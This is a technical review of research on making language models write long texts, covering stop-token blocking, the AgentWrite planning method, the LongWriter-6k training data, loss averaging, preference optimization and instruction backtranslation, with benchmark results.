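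Bai and colleagues therefore argue that developers cannot lift the limit by training on ordinary responses from existing models, or by repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own responses. This argument applies only when each training response comes from a single call to the model. A program can call the same model many times, ask for a different part each time, and join the parts into a text longer than any one response.

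## Making an unchanged chat model write more

A program can also lengthen a chat model's output by blocking the stop token, which, like splitting a task over several calls, requires no training. Blocking the stop token should produce a full-length text if the model stops early only because it learned to end its responses early. Both methods should fail if the model cannot continue a long text at all.

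### Blocking the stop token

Bai and colleagues tested GLM-4-9B-chat, which is built on the same base model they used in their filtering experiment. They gave it the LongWrite-Ruler prompts and kept it from stopping by setting the stop token's probability to zero until the response reached the requested length. The model first wrote its usual response, then repeated that response many times or produced strings of repeated words and even emojis. The researchers did not score these results, but they found nothing meaningful in the added text.

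Blocking the stop token divides the probability of every other token by 1 − h_t, where h_t is the probability of the stop token at step t. In the middle of a paragraph, h_t is close to zero, so the other probabilities barely change. At the end of a finished response, h_t might be 0.99, and the tokens that shared the remaining 1% become a hundred times more probable. Fine-tuning has hardly prepared the model to choose among them, because nothing follows a finished response in its training examples.

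The block also takes effect too late to change the plan of the text, because by then the model has covered the subject as a short article would and written a conclusion. The small LSTMs that Newman and colleagues studied also repeated themselves when forced past their usual stopping point. The test therefore shows that the stop token alone does not keep GLM-4-9B-chat's responses short. It does not show whether the model could write a long text if it planned one from the start.

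Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, tried many more settings. They forced a high minimum length and chose the other settings at random, including the repetition penalty and the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. GPT-4o scored the responses, and human raters saw only the top 1%. Even among these, ratings fell sharply beyond 2,000 words. Selecting the top 1% largely makes up for the many poor settings that random choice must have produced. The result makes it unlikely that GLM-4-9B-chat failed only because it had no repetition penalty.

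Blocking works better when the software also supplies a way to continue. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker that ends their model's reasoning and inserted the word "Wait" in its place. The number of correct answers on 30 competition problems rose from 15 to 17. The gain levelled off after six insertions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports a similar test in which average reasoning grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000 while accuracy steadily fell. "Wait" prompts the model to check its answer, which is normal in the middle of reasoning, but there is only so much to check. An essay that has reached its conclusion has no equally natural continuation.

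### Planning a text and writing it in parts

The other method, a program by Bai and colleagues called AgentWrite, avoids the problem of the finished response by making a model plan a long text and then write it one part per call.

In the first call, the model receives the user's request and an instruction to plan the text as a list of parts, each with a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. Shorter parts would make the text fragmented, and GPT-4o often fell short of the word count when a part was longer than 1,000 words. In the researchers' example, a request for 30,000 words on the Roman Empire becomes a plan of 15 parts, beginning with 700 words on the empire's origins and 800 on its founding, and ending with a 500-word summary.

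The program then calls the model once for each part, in order. Each prompt contains the user's request, the whole plan, all the text written so far, the plan's line for the next part, and an instruction to write only that part. When the last part is done, the program joins the parts.

When a model writes a long text in parts, each part is a separate response, so the model stops at lengths that are common in its fine-tuning data. The earlier parts go in the prompt, which is limited only by the much larger context window. However, rereading them takes a lot of computation. For a text of 10,000 words in 20 equal parts, the model rereads 95,000 words in total, and doubling the length of the text while keeping the parts the same size roughly quadruples that number.

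### Measuring length and quality

Bai and colleagues evaluated AgentWrite on the 120 user prompts described earlier, a test they call LongBench-Write. Half of the prompts are in English and half in Chinese, and 27 of them request 4,000 words or more. The length score S_l compares the requested length l with the actual length l′:

S_l = 100 × max(0, 1 − (l′/l − 1)/3) if l′ > l

S_l = 100 × max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2) if l′ ≤ l

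For a request of 10,000 words, a response of 2,000 words scores 0, one of 5,000 scores 50 and one of 20,000 scores 67. The researchers consider a response that is too short worse than one that is too long, so the formula penalizes it more heavily. Responses of 300 and 3,000 words to the same request both score 0, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

GPT-4o gives each response a separate quality score, also out of 100, for relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. Its instructions are to ignore length. The rank correlation between its ratings and those of human raters was 0.51, compared with 0.55 between human raters.

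The table gives the results for requests of 4,000 words or more.

| Model | Length score, single response | Length score, AgentWrite | Quality score, single response | Quality score, AgentWrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.6 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 0.2 | 55.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 51.8 | 57.1 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 3.8 | 63.6 | 74.7 | 71.5 |

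GLM-4-9B-chat is the most informative case because it was also used in the stop-token test. In that test it produced repeated words and emojis, but under the other method, with the same parameters, it wrote long texts of about its usual quality.

The open models still fell well short of the requested lengths. If all of a model's responses fell short by the same proportion, a score of 55.8 would correspond to 53% of the requested length, and GPT-4o's 86.8 to 79%. On LongWrite-Ruler, AgentWrite raised GPT-4o's maximum from about 2,000 words to about 20,000, although the longest requests were for 30,000. Planning may account for some of the shortfall, since fifteen parts of at most 1,000 words each, as in the Roman Empire example, cannot add up to more than 15,000.

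### How good the joined texts are

Bai and colleagues also read GPT-4o's responses to the 58 prompts that requested at least 2,000 words and sorted them by quality, disregarding length. AgentWrite reduced poor responses from 20 to 5 and raised high-quality ones from 20 to 26. Without it, GPT-4o often answered requests for very long texts with only an outline, and its papers and reports tended to be too general.

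The automatic judge's quality scores did not show this improvement. On the same 58 prompts, they averaged 89.4 for single responses and 88.9 with AgentWrite. The judge evidently gave high scores to some responses that human readers considered poor, so the similar quality scores in the table are only weak evidence that splitting the task leaves quality unchanged.

The human readers also noticed that the joined texts occasionally repeated themselves, and that almost every paragraph ended with a summary or a look ahead, which made the writing seem mechanical. Short chat responses often end this way, so the model may be ending each part as if it were a complete response.

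In another version of AgentWrite, the model wrote all the parts in parallel, with the plan but without the other parts. The length score for the longest requests hardly changed, at 87.3, but the coherence score over all 120 prompts fell from 93.3 to 88.5. AgentWrite was used only for the 58 longer requests, so the coherence score for those fell by about 10 points. A plan is therefore enough to reach the length, but the model needs the earlier text to connect the parts.

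The model may not use all of the earlier text it is given. *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation* (2025) reports that AgentWrite works better with short prompts than long ones, because the model tends to neglect material in the middle of a long input.

Planning before writing has since become one of the main approaches to long texts, according to *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026). Later systems also avoid rereading the whole text as they write. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had models write stories chapter by chapter from an outline and a structured record of the characters, past events and unresolved plot threads. The model could look up earlier chapters when the record was not enough. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both wrote stories of roughly 100,000 words this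 way. When asked to write 10,000 words in one call, only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts and 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's came within 20% of that length.

An automatic judge found about 7 contradictions per 10,000 words near the end of 100,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, only slightly more than in their 10,000-word stories. When the models relied on a free-text summary that they rewrote after each chapter, the rates at 100,000 words were 11.8 for DeepSeek and 9.4 for Luna. Repeated calls to a model can thus extend a text almost indefinitely, but the text's consistency depends on what each call passes to the next.

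### From separate parts to a single response

With AgentWrite, a chat model can write the twentieth part of a text when given the first nineteen, a plan and an instruction to continue. The same model writes the plan, so it can also organize enough material for a long text. The 2,000-word limit is therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to continue long texts.

However, the program keeps track of the plan, begins each new part and repeats the request every time. In a single response, the model would have to keep track of the plan itself, recognize that a part was complete and begin the next without prompting. Success at writing the parts separately does not prove that the model can do this reliably over 10,000 words.

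He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, found signs that models stop using the request partway through a long response. They measured attention, the weight that the network gives to earlier tokens, while a small Qwen2.5 model wrote a diary that was supposed to have 40 sections. For about 1,500 tokens, attention to the requirements in the prompt rose at the start of each section. It then dropped to almost nothing, and the model began to repeat itself. The researchers treat this as a correlation, since the loss of attention could be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. If it is a cause, AgentWrite would counteract it by restating the request before every part.

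A prompt can help guide the length of a single response. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) instructed models to put a number before every word and count down to zero. On LIFEBench prompts with ten target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words or Chinese characters, GPT-4.1's average length score, as defined by the benchmark, rose from 62.9 to 85.9. Each number makes the next one easy to predict, so the model is more likely to continue until it reaches zero.

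The countdown can make the writing worse. On a set of general questions with shorter target lengths, GPT-4.1's quality score fell from 4.84 to 4.06 out of 10. Xie and Lee did not measure quality on the longest texts. The numbers also count toward the model's output limit. A text of 8,192 English words with a number before each would exceed GPT-4o mini's limit of 16,384 tokens, which may help explain why that model's score fell sharply at the longest targets.

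GLoBo, a method from He and colleagues, came closer to a direct test. It changes token probabilities while the model writes, blocking the stop token until the last section and banning closing phrases such as "I hope these". When a section reaches its target length, the software waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph and then makes the next section's title much more probable. If neither ends within about 100 tokens, the software forces the title anyway.

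When asked for a 100-section story of about 20,000 words, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote an average of 445 words by itself and 15,651 with GLoBo. The best of four simpler decoding methods reached 4,470 words. An automatic judge gave the versions with and without GLoBo the same quality score, 86.7%. The section titles serve much the same purpose as the lines of AgentWrite's plan, since both show the model what to begin next.

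GLoBo also worked on LongBench-Write, where the software had no titles to insert. It blocked the stop token and closing phrases until the response reached the requested length, and at intervals it made punctuation and line breaks more probable. For requests of 4,000 words or more, the length score was 89.9 and the quality score 86.8. The length score is high largely because the model could not stop early. The quality score is more informative, because GLM-4-9B-chat had produced only repetition when its stop token was blocked in an earlier test. GLoBo probably did better because it discourages the model from writing an ending, while the earlier test only prevented the model from stopping after it had written one.

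This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the quality score is the kind that missed poor responses in the human check of GPT-4o, although He and colleagues report that a small blind evaluation by human readers agreed with their automatic results. Second, Qwen2.5 may have had an advantage that the chat models of early 2024 lacked. Quan and colleagues state that the Qwen2.5 models incorporate their training method for longer output, which raised the length from 1,000 words to 8,000. GLoBo may therefore have relied on an ability that came from training on long responses. But that training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GLoBo also improved the results of Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a Qwen model.

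## Training on 6,000 synthetic long responses

If chat models stop early because their fine-tuning data contain few long responses, adding long responses should raise the limit. The chat models of 2024 did not write long responses in a single call, but AgentWrite could produce them by joining parts from many calls. Bai and colleagues used AgentWrite to build LongWriter-6k, a set of 6,000 instructions with long responses, and fine-tuned two base models on it.

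### Building LongWriter-6k

The researchers took 3,000 instructions, mostly in Chinese, from GLM-4's fine-tuning data and another 3,000, mostly in English, from the WildChat log. GPT-4o selected them by judging whether each candidate called for an article of more than 2,000 words or, if it stated no length, whether the user seemed to want a text that long. The researchers then used rules to remove toxic instructions and those meant for scraping data. They checked the selection by hand and found that over 95% of the instructions required several thousand words.

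GPT-4o wrote the responses through AgentWrite. The researchers deleted leftover labels such as "paragraph 1" and dropped about 0.2% of the responses because they were too short or because a plan with too many steps had made the output fail. The remaining responses range from 2,000 to 32,000 words, with lengths spread fairly evenly between 2,000 and 10,000 and fewer than 100 responses at 20,000 or more.

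Each training example pairs the user's original instruction with the joined text, leaving out the plan and the intermediate prompts. A student model can therefore train on a single response of, say, 8,000 words, although GPT-4o never wrote that much in one call. This avoids the length limit that students otherwise inherit from their teachers.

Bai and colleagues mixed LongWriter-6k with the 180,000 ordinary chat examples from their filtering experiment. Only about 180 of the chat examples exceed 2,000 words, so the new data multiplied the number of long responses by more than 30 while adding about 3% to the number of examples. They trained GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture for four passes, on one machine with eight GPUs, to produce LongWriter-9B and LongWriter-8B.

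### Weighting long and short responses

A small share of long examples can have even less influence than their number suggests, depending on how the training software averages the loss. Suppose a batch contains M responses, and response i has N_i tokens and a total loss of L_i. The software can average within each response first and then over responses, or it can average over all the tokens at once:

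per response: (1/M) × (L_1/N_1 + L_2/N_2 + … + L_M/N_M)

per token: (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_M) / (N_1 + N_2 + … + N_M)

If a batch has one response with 100 tokens and one with 9,900, averaging the loss per response makes each response contribute half of it. A token in the short response then has a weight of 1/200, and a token in the long one has a weight of 1/19,800, which is 99 times smaller. Averaging per token gives all 10,000 tokens the same weight.

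The choice of averaging also affects the stop probability the model learns. At token 100, the short response ends and the long one continues. If the model cannot tell from the prompt or the text which length is wanted, averaging per token gives these two events equal weight, and the loss is smallest when the stop probability there is 1/2. Averaging per response gives the ending 99 times the weight of the continuation, so the loss is smallest at 0.99, and the model would learn to continue only 1% of the time. The long response's later tokens, from which the model could learn to keep a subject going, lose weight in the same proportion.

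Bai and colleagues found that averaging the loss per response made their models worse at tasks with long outputs, though they give no figures, and they switched to averaging it per token. Averaging per response would have given LongWriter-6k about 3% of the weight in their training mixture, while averaging per token must have given it more than a fifth. An even spread between 2,000 and 10,000 words implies that its responses average about 6,000 words and total about 36 million. Judging from their length distribution, the ordinary examples cannot total much more than 120 million words.

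A few months earlier, several of the same researchers had made the opposite choice in *LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to answer questions about documents of up to 64,000 tokens. To save time, their software packed several examples into each training sequence and gave each pack equal weight. Responses about long documents therefore counted for more, because they shared their packs with fewer others. *LongAlign* restored equal weight per response, which raised one model's score on questions about long documents from 5.76 to 6.21 out of 10 and another's from 5.89 to 6.10. The two choices are compatible because the long part of a *LongAlign* example is the prompt, which does not enter the loss, while the long part of a LongWriter-6k example is the response.

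*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) also reports that averaging over sequences skewed training and changed the intended proportions of different kinds of data, and it too switched to averaging over tokens. In reinforcement learning, where training discourages bad responses as well as encouraging good ones, averaging per response can have the opposite effect. *DAPO* (2025) found that it let responses grow too long because it penalized the faults of long responses too weakly. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), if two runs differ only in the line of code that sets the averaging, one can drift towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones.

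### Longer responses from the same base models

The table shows LongBench-Write length scores by the number of words requested. The first two rows come from the same base model and differ only in the 6,000 added examples.

| Model | Under 500 | 500 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 4,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, ordinary examples only | 83.8 | 77.8 | 25.7 | 0 |
| LongWriter-9B | 83.9 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 80.3 |
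| LongWriter-9B after DPO | 82.5 | 81.7 | 76.8 | 90.3 |
| LongWriter-8B (from Llama-3.1-8B) | 80.2 | 74.5 | 78.1 | 77.9 |

As in the filtering experiment, each row comes from one training run, but a rise from 0 to 80.3 is far too large to be due to chance. The result for Llama-3.1-8B shows that the effect is not specific to GLM-4-9B. The mean response lengths, in words for English and characters for Chinese, show the same change.

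| Model | Requests under 500 words (mean 294) | 500 to 2,000 (mean 894) | 2,000 to 4,000 (mean 2,477) | 4,000 or more (mean 8,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 317 | 758 | 1,154 | 1,156 |
| LongWriter-9B | 326 | 1,112 | 3,371 | 7,528 |
| LongWriter-9B after DPO | 317 | 1,005 | 2,972 | 8,598 |
| LongWriter-8B | 356 | 871 | 4,373 | 7,630 |

Short requests still get short responses, so the long examples did not make the models wordier on every request. But all the prompts in this test state a length, so the table doesn't show how much the models write when the user doesn't specify one. When asked for 2,000 to 4,000 words, the LongWriter models tend to write too much, and LongWriter-8B exceeded the mean requested length by 77%.

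The mean for the longest requests also makes LongWriter-9B look more accurate than it is. Its responses averaged 7,528 words against a mean request of 8,000, or 94%. If every response had been 94% of the requested length, its length score would have been about 97. It scored 80.3, so some responses must have been well over or under the target. Its median response was longer than the median request (6,678 words against 6,000), even though its mean response was shorter than the mean request, so it probably overshot many of the shorter targets and fell short of the longest ones.

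LongWriter-9B also did better in a single response than GLM-4-9B-chat, which scored 55.8 for length on the longest requests when it used AgentWrite. This is partly because LongWriter-9B's long training examples came from GPT-4o, which scored 86.8 through AgentWrite. Writing in a single response also avoids rereading the earlier text before each new part. LongWriter-9B takes about 55 seconds to write 10,000 tokens on one GPU.

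LongWriter-9B can evidently keep track of a several-thousand-word text without a program to restate the plan and begin each part. Bai and colleagues also trained a version on responses that began with GPT-4o's plan, so that it would write a plan first. For the longest requests, the length score rose only from 80.3 to 81.4, and the quality score fell from 77.3 to 75.0. The researchers suggest that the model learns to plan without writing the plan down. Section titles may partly replace a written plan, since AgentWrite's instructions let GPT-4o give each part a title.

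*WritingBench* later found LongWriter to be one of only two models whose responses ran well beyond 3,000 tokens. The paper attributes this to architectural optimizations, but Bai and colleagues changed only the training data.

### What direct preference optimization added

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Bai and colleagues applied it to LongWriter-9B with about 50,000 pairs from GLM-4's training and 4,000 new pairs for long writing tasks. To make each new pair, they had LongWriter-9B write four responses to one instruction and scored each for quality and length. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

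For requests of 4,000 words or more, the length score rose from 80.3 to 90.3. The researchers used the benchmark's own length score formula when they ranked the responses, so DPO trained the model directly on the quantity they later measured, which makes the gain less surprising. The method needs a model that already writes long responses, because if all four attempts stopped at 1,000 words, there would be no long response to prefer.

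The quality score over all prompts rose from 82.3 to 85.4. The gain came from the Chinese prompts, since the score on the English ones fell slightly, from 83.5 to 83.1. Human annotators preferred the DPO version to LongWriter-9B in 58% of comparisons and rated it about equal to GPT-4o. They ranked the responses as a whole, so GPT-4o may have ranked lower because its responses were shorter than requested.

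### Effects on quality

Adding LongWriter-6k to the training data for GLM-4-9B raised the model's quality score over all prompts from 77.1 to 82.3. Most of the improvement was in breadth and depth, and the largest gain was on requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words.

The drawbacks appear in comparison with a finished chat model. Bai and colleagues consider GLM-4-9B-chat and the DPO version of LongWriter-9B the fairest pair, since their training differs mainly in the AgentWrite data. Their overall quality scores are almost identical, at 85.5 and 85.4. LongWriter scored higher on breadth and depth (72.7 against 65.4), but lower on coherence (87.5 against 90.6), clarity (83.1 against 86.3) and reading experience (75.8 against 78.4). The researchers noticed awkward transitions and occasional repeated patterns in the longer texts.

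These faults resemble those of the training examples. When GPT-4o wrote through AgentWrite instead of in one response, its coherence score fell from 95.2 to 93.3 and its clarity score from 93.8 to 89.6, while its score for breadth and depth rose from 78.1 to 83.1. The model trained on the joined texts seems to have learned their flaws along with their length. *LongWriter-Zero* lists similar faults in long-output models generally, including contradictions, repetitive phrasing and drifting off topic.

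The effect depends on the kind of writing. The quality score fell from 82.6 to 76.1 for literature and creative writing and from 91.3 to 86.9 for news reports. It rose in the other five categories, for example from 83.0 to 88.1 for academic writing. Bai and colleagues suspect that writing in separate parts suits papers better than stories, because a paper's sections can be somewhat independent. Most categories have fewer than 20 prompts, so small changes are weak evidence, but creative writing has 31 prompts and the largest change.

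The quality score fell from 89.9 to 88.2 for requests under 500 words and from 88.5 to 86.1 for those of 500 to 2,000 words, but it rose for longer requests. The totals are nearly identical because a small loss on the tasks the chat model already did well offset a gain on those it did badly. GPT-4o, which also wrote the long training examples, gave all these ratings and may favor text that resembles its own.

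### Measuring coherence by prediction loss

A model could reach 8,000 words by stringing together passages that have little to do with one another. To test for this, Bai and colleagues collected about 100 texts of more than 8,192 tokens from the LongWriter models. They had two existing models, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, read each text and predict every token from those before it. They then plotted the average loss up to each position t:

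A(t) = −(1/t) × [log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))]

A lower A(t) means better prediction. If later parts of a text depend on earlier ones, for example by mentioning a character introduced in the first chapter or using a term defined in the introduction, the earlier parts make the later ones easier to predict, and A(t) falls. For both models, A(t) fell substantially over the length of the texts, which the researchers take as a sign that the parts are connected.

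Repetition also makes A(t) fall, so by this measure a text that repeats itself would look more connected than an essay that keeps introducing new material. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens has a mean loss of 2.0 per token, and the text then repeats it word for word, with the reading model predicting each copied token at a loss of 0.1. A(t) drops to 1.05 after one copy and below 0.6 after three.

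Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had to deal with that problem in *Long Context is Not Long at All*, which Bai and colleagues cite for using prediction loss in this way. They looked for training documents whose parts depend on one another over long distances by measuring how much each earlier segment improved the prediction of a later one. Documents with repeated text got very high scores, and the extreme case was a document made of a single repeated token. The researchers therefore lowered the score of any segment that all the earlier segments helped to predict about equally, since this suggests that they are near copies. Without the correction, the method chose less useful training data, and a model's score on questions about 20 documents fell from 45.2 to 43.2.

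The LongWriter test has no such correction, even though the researchers saw repeated patterns, among other faults, in the texts. It also lacks a comparison with human writing of the same length. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) notes that most earlier studies found the loss falling with more context in ordinary documents too, so a fall would be expected in nearly any long text. The test does give some evidence that the texts are not unrelated passages strung together, because the loss would jump wherever one passage gave way to the next. The lower coherence scores and the reports of awkward transitions are better evidence about subtler problems with coherence.

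### A new limit between 10,000 and 20,000 words

The LongWriter models' longest responses on LongWrite-Ruler were between 10,000 and 20,000 words, although the test included requests for up to 30,000. The longest examples in LongWriter-6k have 32,000 words, so the length of the longest training example alone did not determine how much the models would write.

Bai and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of longer examples. Fewer than 100 of the 186,000 examples (about 0.05%) have 20,000 words or more. In the ordinary data, about 0.1% of examples have more than 2,000 words. In both cases, the limit is near the length at which examples become very rare. This fits the account based on stop probabilities, in which a few long examples barely change the share of responses that continue, provided the model treats their prompts like those of the shorter examples.

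Training examples are rare at 20,000 words, and some probably also have responses much shorter than their prompts request, because AgentWrite itself fell well short of requests for 30,000 words. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, found an example in LongWriter-6k that pairs a request for a 50,000-word love story with a 16,199-word response. They also found that only 1,748 of the 6,000 instructions state a length, so the model had few examples from which to learn what a very large word count in a prompt means.

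The training software may also have played a part. It packed examples into sequences of about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words, so a response of 32,000 words (about 43,000 tokens) would not fit. Bai and colleagues don't say whether they cut such responses short or left them out. Leaving them out would make the longest examples even rarer. Cutting off their endings might instead lead the model to write more, judging by the much longer reasoning that Muennighoff and colleagues got from training on examples cut short.

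The test also imposed a similar limit. The researchers capped the output of open models at 32,768 tokens, so no English response could be much longer than 24,000 words. THUDM, the Tsinghua University group that released LongWriter-9B, uses the same cap in its sample code. The greatest lengths are averages over eight prompts, so a model that reached the cap on some prompts and stopped early on others would also appear to have a limit below 20,000 words. The researchers do not report checking whether any response reached the cap, though they did for the eight earlier models.

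They expect that longer training examples could raise the limit to 100,000 words or more. In English, that would take over 130,000 tokens, slightly more than both base models' 128,000-token context windows, so longer examples alone would not be enough.

The researchers did not test how much rarity matters by varying the number of examples above 20,000 words while keeping the longest one fixed. The limited evidence suggests that the share of long examples matters more than their absolute number. Chen and colleagues selected 666 examples from LongWriter-6k, mixed them with 13,320 ordinary ones and trained GLM-4-9B-chat on the result. Its length score over all prompts was 77.4, close to LongWriter-9B's 78.6. It was trained on a ninth as many long examples, but they made up 4.8% of its training mixture, compared with 3.2% for LongWriter-9B. The comparison is imperfect because GLM-4-9B-chat had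 already been through chat training and because Chen and colleagues chose the 666 examples for how well each response matched the requested length.

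## Which long examples work

Adding long responses to the training data does not always make a model write longer texts. LongWriter-6k paired real users' requests with GPT-4o's responses. Novels, blog posts and web pages are a cheaper source of long responses, but they come without instructions. Instruction backtranslation supplies these by having a model read an existing text and write an instruction that the text would fulfill.

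### Human texts with instructions added afterwards

Two months before LongWriter appeared, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) built 20,000 training and test examples this way for *Suri*. Roughly equal numbers of the texts came from fan fiction, published books and web pages. To save computation, the researchers cut them to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. GPT-4 Turbo then read each text and wrote an instruction with one main goal and about ten constraints on content or style, such as short, choppy sentences for emphasis. Its prompt did not tell it to mention length. Three people checked 30 of the examples and found that the texts fully met about 87% of the constraints.

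The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on 10,000 of these examples. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's own parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. One version had only supervised fine-tuning. The other used I-ORPO, a method of their own that avoids asking people to choose between pairs of long responses. It takes a single response y and compares its correct instruction x with a corrupted instruction x′, in which GPT-4 Turbo has changed the constraints so that y no longer meets them. The loss for each example is

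SFT loss + 0.4 × log(1 + odds(y | x′) / odds(y | x))

where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a response with probability p. The second term shrinks as the correct instruction makes the text more likely than the corrupted one does. Because both instructions come with the same response, this term does not directly favor long responses over short ones.

The test used 5,000 further instructions of the same kind, each with a request for 5,000 tokens. The SFT version wrote about 4,800 tokens on average and the I-ORPO version about 5,100, compared with 1,100 for the original Mistral model. The training responses averaged about 4,400 tokens, so a model could have done nearly as well by matching that length regardless of the number in the prompt.

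The longer responses were somewhat more repetitive. A five-word phrase appeared at least three times in 29% of the SFT version's responses and 24% of the I-ORPO version's, compared with 12% of the original model's. However, repetition was no more frequent after the first 2,048 tokens than before. Human readers found that both versions satisfied about two thirds of the constraints, but judged the I-ORPO version more coherent in 72% of comparisons.

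The SFT version sometimes left its stories unfinished. Pham and colleagues attribute this to training texts that lost their endings when they were shortened. Their training format puts a stop token after every response, so a novel cut off after 5,000 words trains the model to stop in the middle of a plot. Muennighoff and colleagues' shortened reasoning examples had the opposite effect because they broke off without training the model to stop.

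Bai and colleagues later ran the I-ORPO version on LongBench-Write.

| Requested length (words) | Mean request | Mean response | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 294 | 539 | 78.3 | 60.6 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 894 | 956 | 68.3 | 62.6 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 2,477 | 2,193 | 66.6 | 45.7 |
| 4,000 or more | 8,000 | 2,668 | 22.6 | 44.0 |

On the longest requests, the model averaged 2,668 words, more than any of the eight chat models that Bai and colleagues tested, but only a third of the average length requested. The same model wrote roughly 3,800 words for Suri's own instructions, even though those called for shorter responses. The Chinese prompts in LongBench-Write may account for part of the difference.

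Language affected quality, as Suri contains only English text. The model's overall quality score was 53.5, the lowest in the comparison. It scored 67.6 on the English prompts, which implies about 39 on the Chinese ones. Even the English score was below the 76.3 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bai and colleagues did not test Mistral-7B-Instruct without the Suri training, so it is unclear how much of the gap the training caused.

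### Why 6,000 long texts had no effect

Bai and colleagues also tried backtranslation in their own training. They took texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, the same range as in LongWriter-6k, from English and Chinese pretraining data. Another model, GLM-4-Long, selected the better-written ones and wrote an instruction for each. The researchers then trained GLM-4-9B on 6,000 of these examples mixed with the usual 180,000 chat examples.

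The length score for requests of 4,000 words or more was 0, the same as without any added long examples. For requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words, it was 18.1, lower than the 25.7 from ordinary examples alone. LongWriter-6k had raised both scores above 75 with the same number of examples.

Bai and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the texts were of poor quality, since many came from web pages with messy formatting and other noise. The second is that backtranslated instructions differ from those real users write, so what the model learned from them did not carry over to user requests.

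The quality scores give little support to the first explanation. With the added texts, the model's scores for the four groups of requests average 76.0, close to the 77.1 of the model trained on ordinary examples alone. Bai and colleagues report an overall score of 70.0, which doesn't match that average and appears to be a misprint. For requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words, quality rose from 71.9 to 75.0. If the model had been imitating messy web pages when it answered users, its writing should have become noticeably worse. It seems to have answered much as it would have without the added texts.

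That would happen if the model learned to write long texts only in response to the kind of instruction paired with them in training. If the model treats backtranslated instructions like users' requests, about 6,180 of its 186,000 examples, or 3.3%, teach it to continue past 2,000 words. If it treats them differently, only the original 180,000 examples have instructions like users' requests, and just 0.1% of those have responses that long. The training loss can be equally low in both cases, because the model only has to predict each response from its own instruction.

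Suri's results also fit this account. Its training set had no ordinary chat examples, so the model wasn't trained to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, and some of the added length carried over to its responses to users' requests. But Suri started from a different model and used a different training method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A lack of stated lengths in the instructions probably isn't the whole explanation, because most of the instructions in LongWriter-6k don't state a length either, and that dataset worked. However, the instructions that do state one may account for much of its success, and Bai and colleagues do not say how many of their backtranslated instructions included a number. Their experiment also changed the instructions and the responses together. Writing new instructions for the GPT-4o responses in LongWriter-6k would show which change matters more.

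In *LongWriter-V*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give more evidence that long writing can stay limited to one kind of task. They trained models that read images as well as text. They collected 22,158 instructions and had GPT-4o write the responses through a version of AgentWrite. Of these, 8,115 concerned a single image, 6,313 concerned two to four related images, and 7,730 asked for a lecture script for a set of slides.

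Removing all the examples with several images from the training data lowered the model's overall length score from 82.5 to 60.3. On lecture scripts, the average of its length and quality scores fell from 83.1 to 29.3. The model had still trained on long responses about single images, but this did not teach it to write a long script for a slide deck. The examples with several images may also have had longer responses, in which case removing them would have lowered the length score for that reason too.

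In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) used human texts while trying to avoid both problems that Bai and colleagues identified. They replaced web pages with about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. They also controlled the form of the instructions, since a model without guidance tends to write prompts that sound alike. For each book, their software randomly chose a length, a style of phrasing, a layout and a level of detail, and a model then wrote a prompt to fit. About 30% of the prompts were short and realistic, 60% were of medium length, and 10% were long and structured. Some contained deliberate spelling and punctuation mistakes.

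The examples averaged about 107,000 tokens. The books themselves made up about 60% of the tokens, and plans that a model had derived from the books made up nearly all the rest. The plans range from an outline of the whole book down to individual scenes. The researchers trained a base model, Ministral 3 14B, to write the plans and then the book. They report that the trained model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality.

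Human texts with backtranslated instructions can therefore be useful training data. But the project changed the texts, prompts and format together, and it used no ordinary chat examples. The software also forces the model to follow the order of plans and chapters as it writes. The project's success does not show that more realistic prompts alone would have made Bai and colleagues' experiment succeed.

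### Matching the length to the request

Even real requests can be poor training examples if the responses do not fit them. In their follow-up study, Chen and colleagues first removed the 70.9% of LongWriter-6k whose instructions state no required length. Of the 1,748 remaining examples, some had responses far from the requested length, and others were refusals of only a sentence or two. Chen and colleagues then dropped every example that scored below 80 on the LongBench-Write length score. By the formula, a score of at least 80 requires a response between about 71% and 160% of the requested length. This step removed 62% of the remaining examples and left 666.

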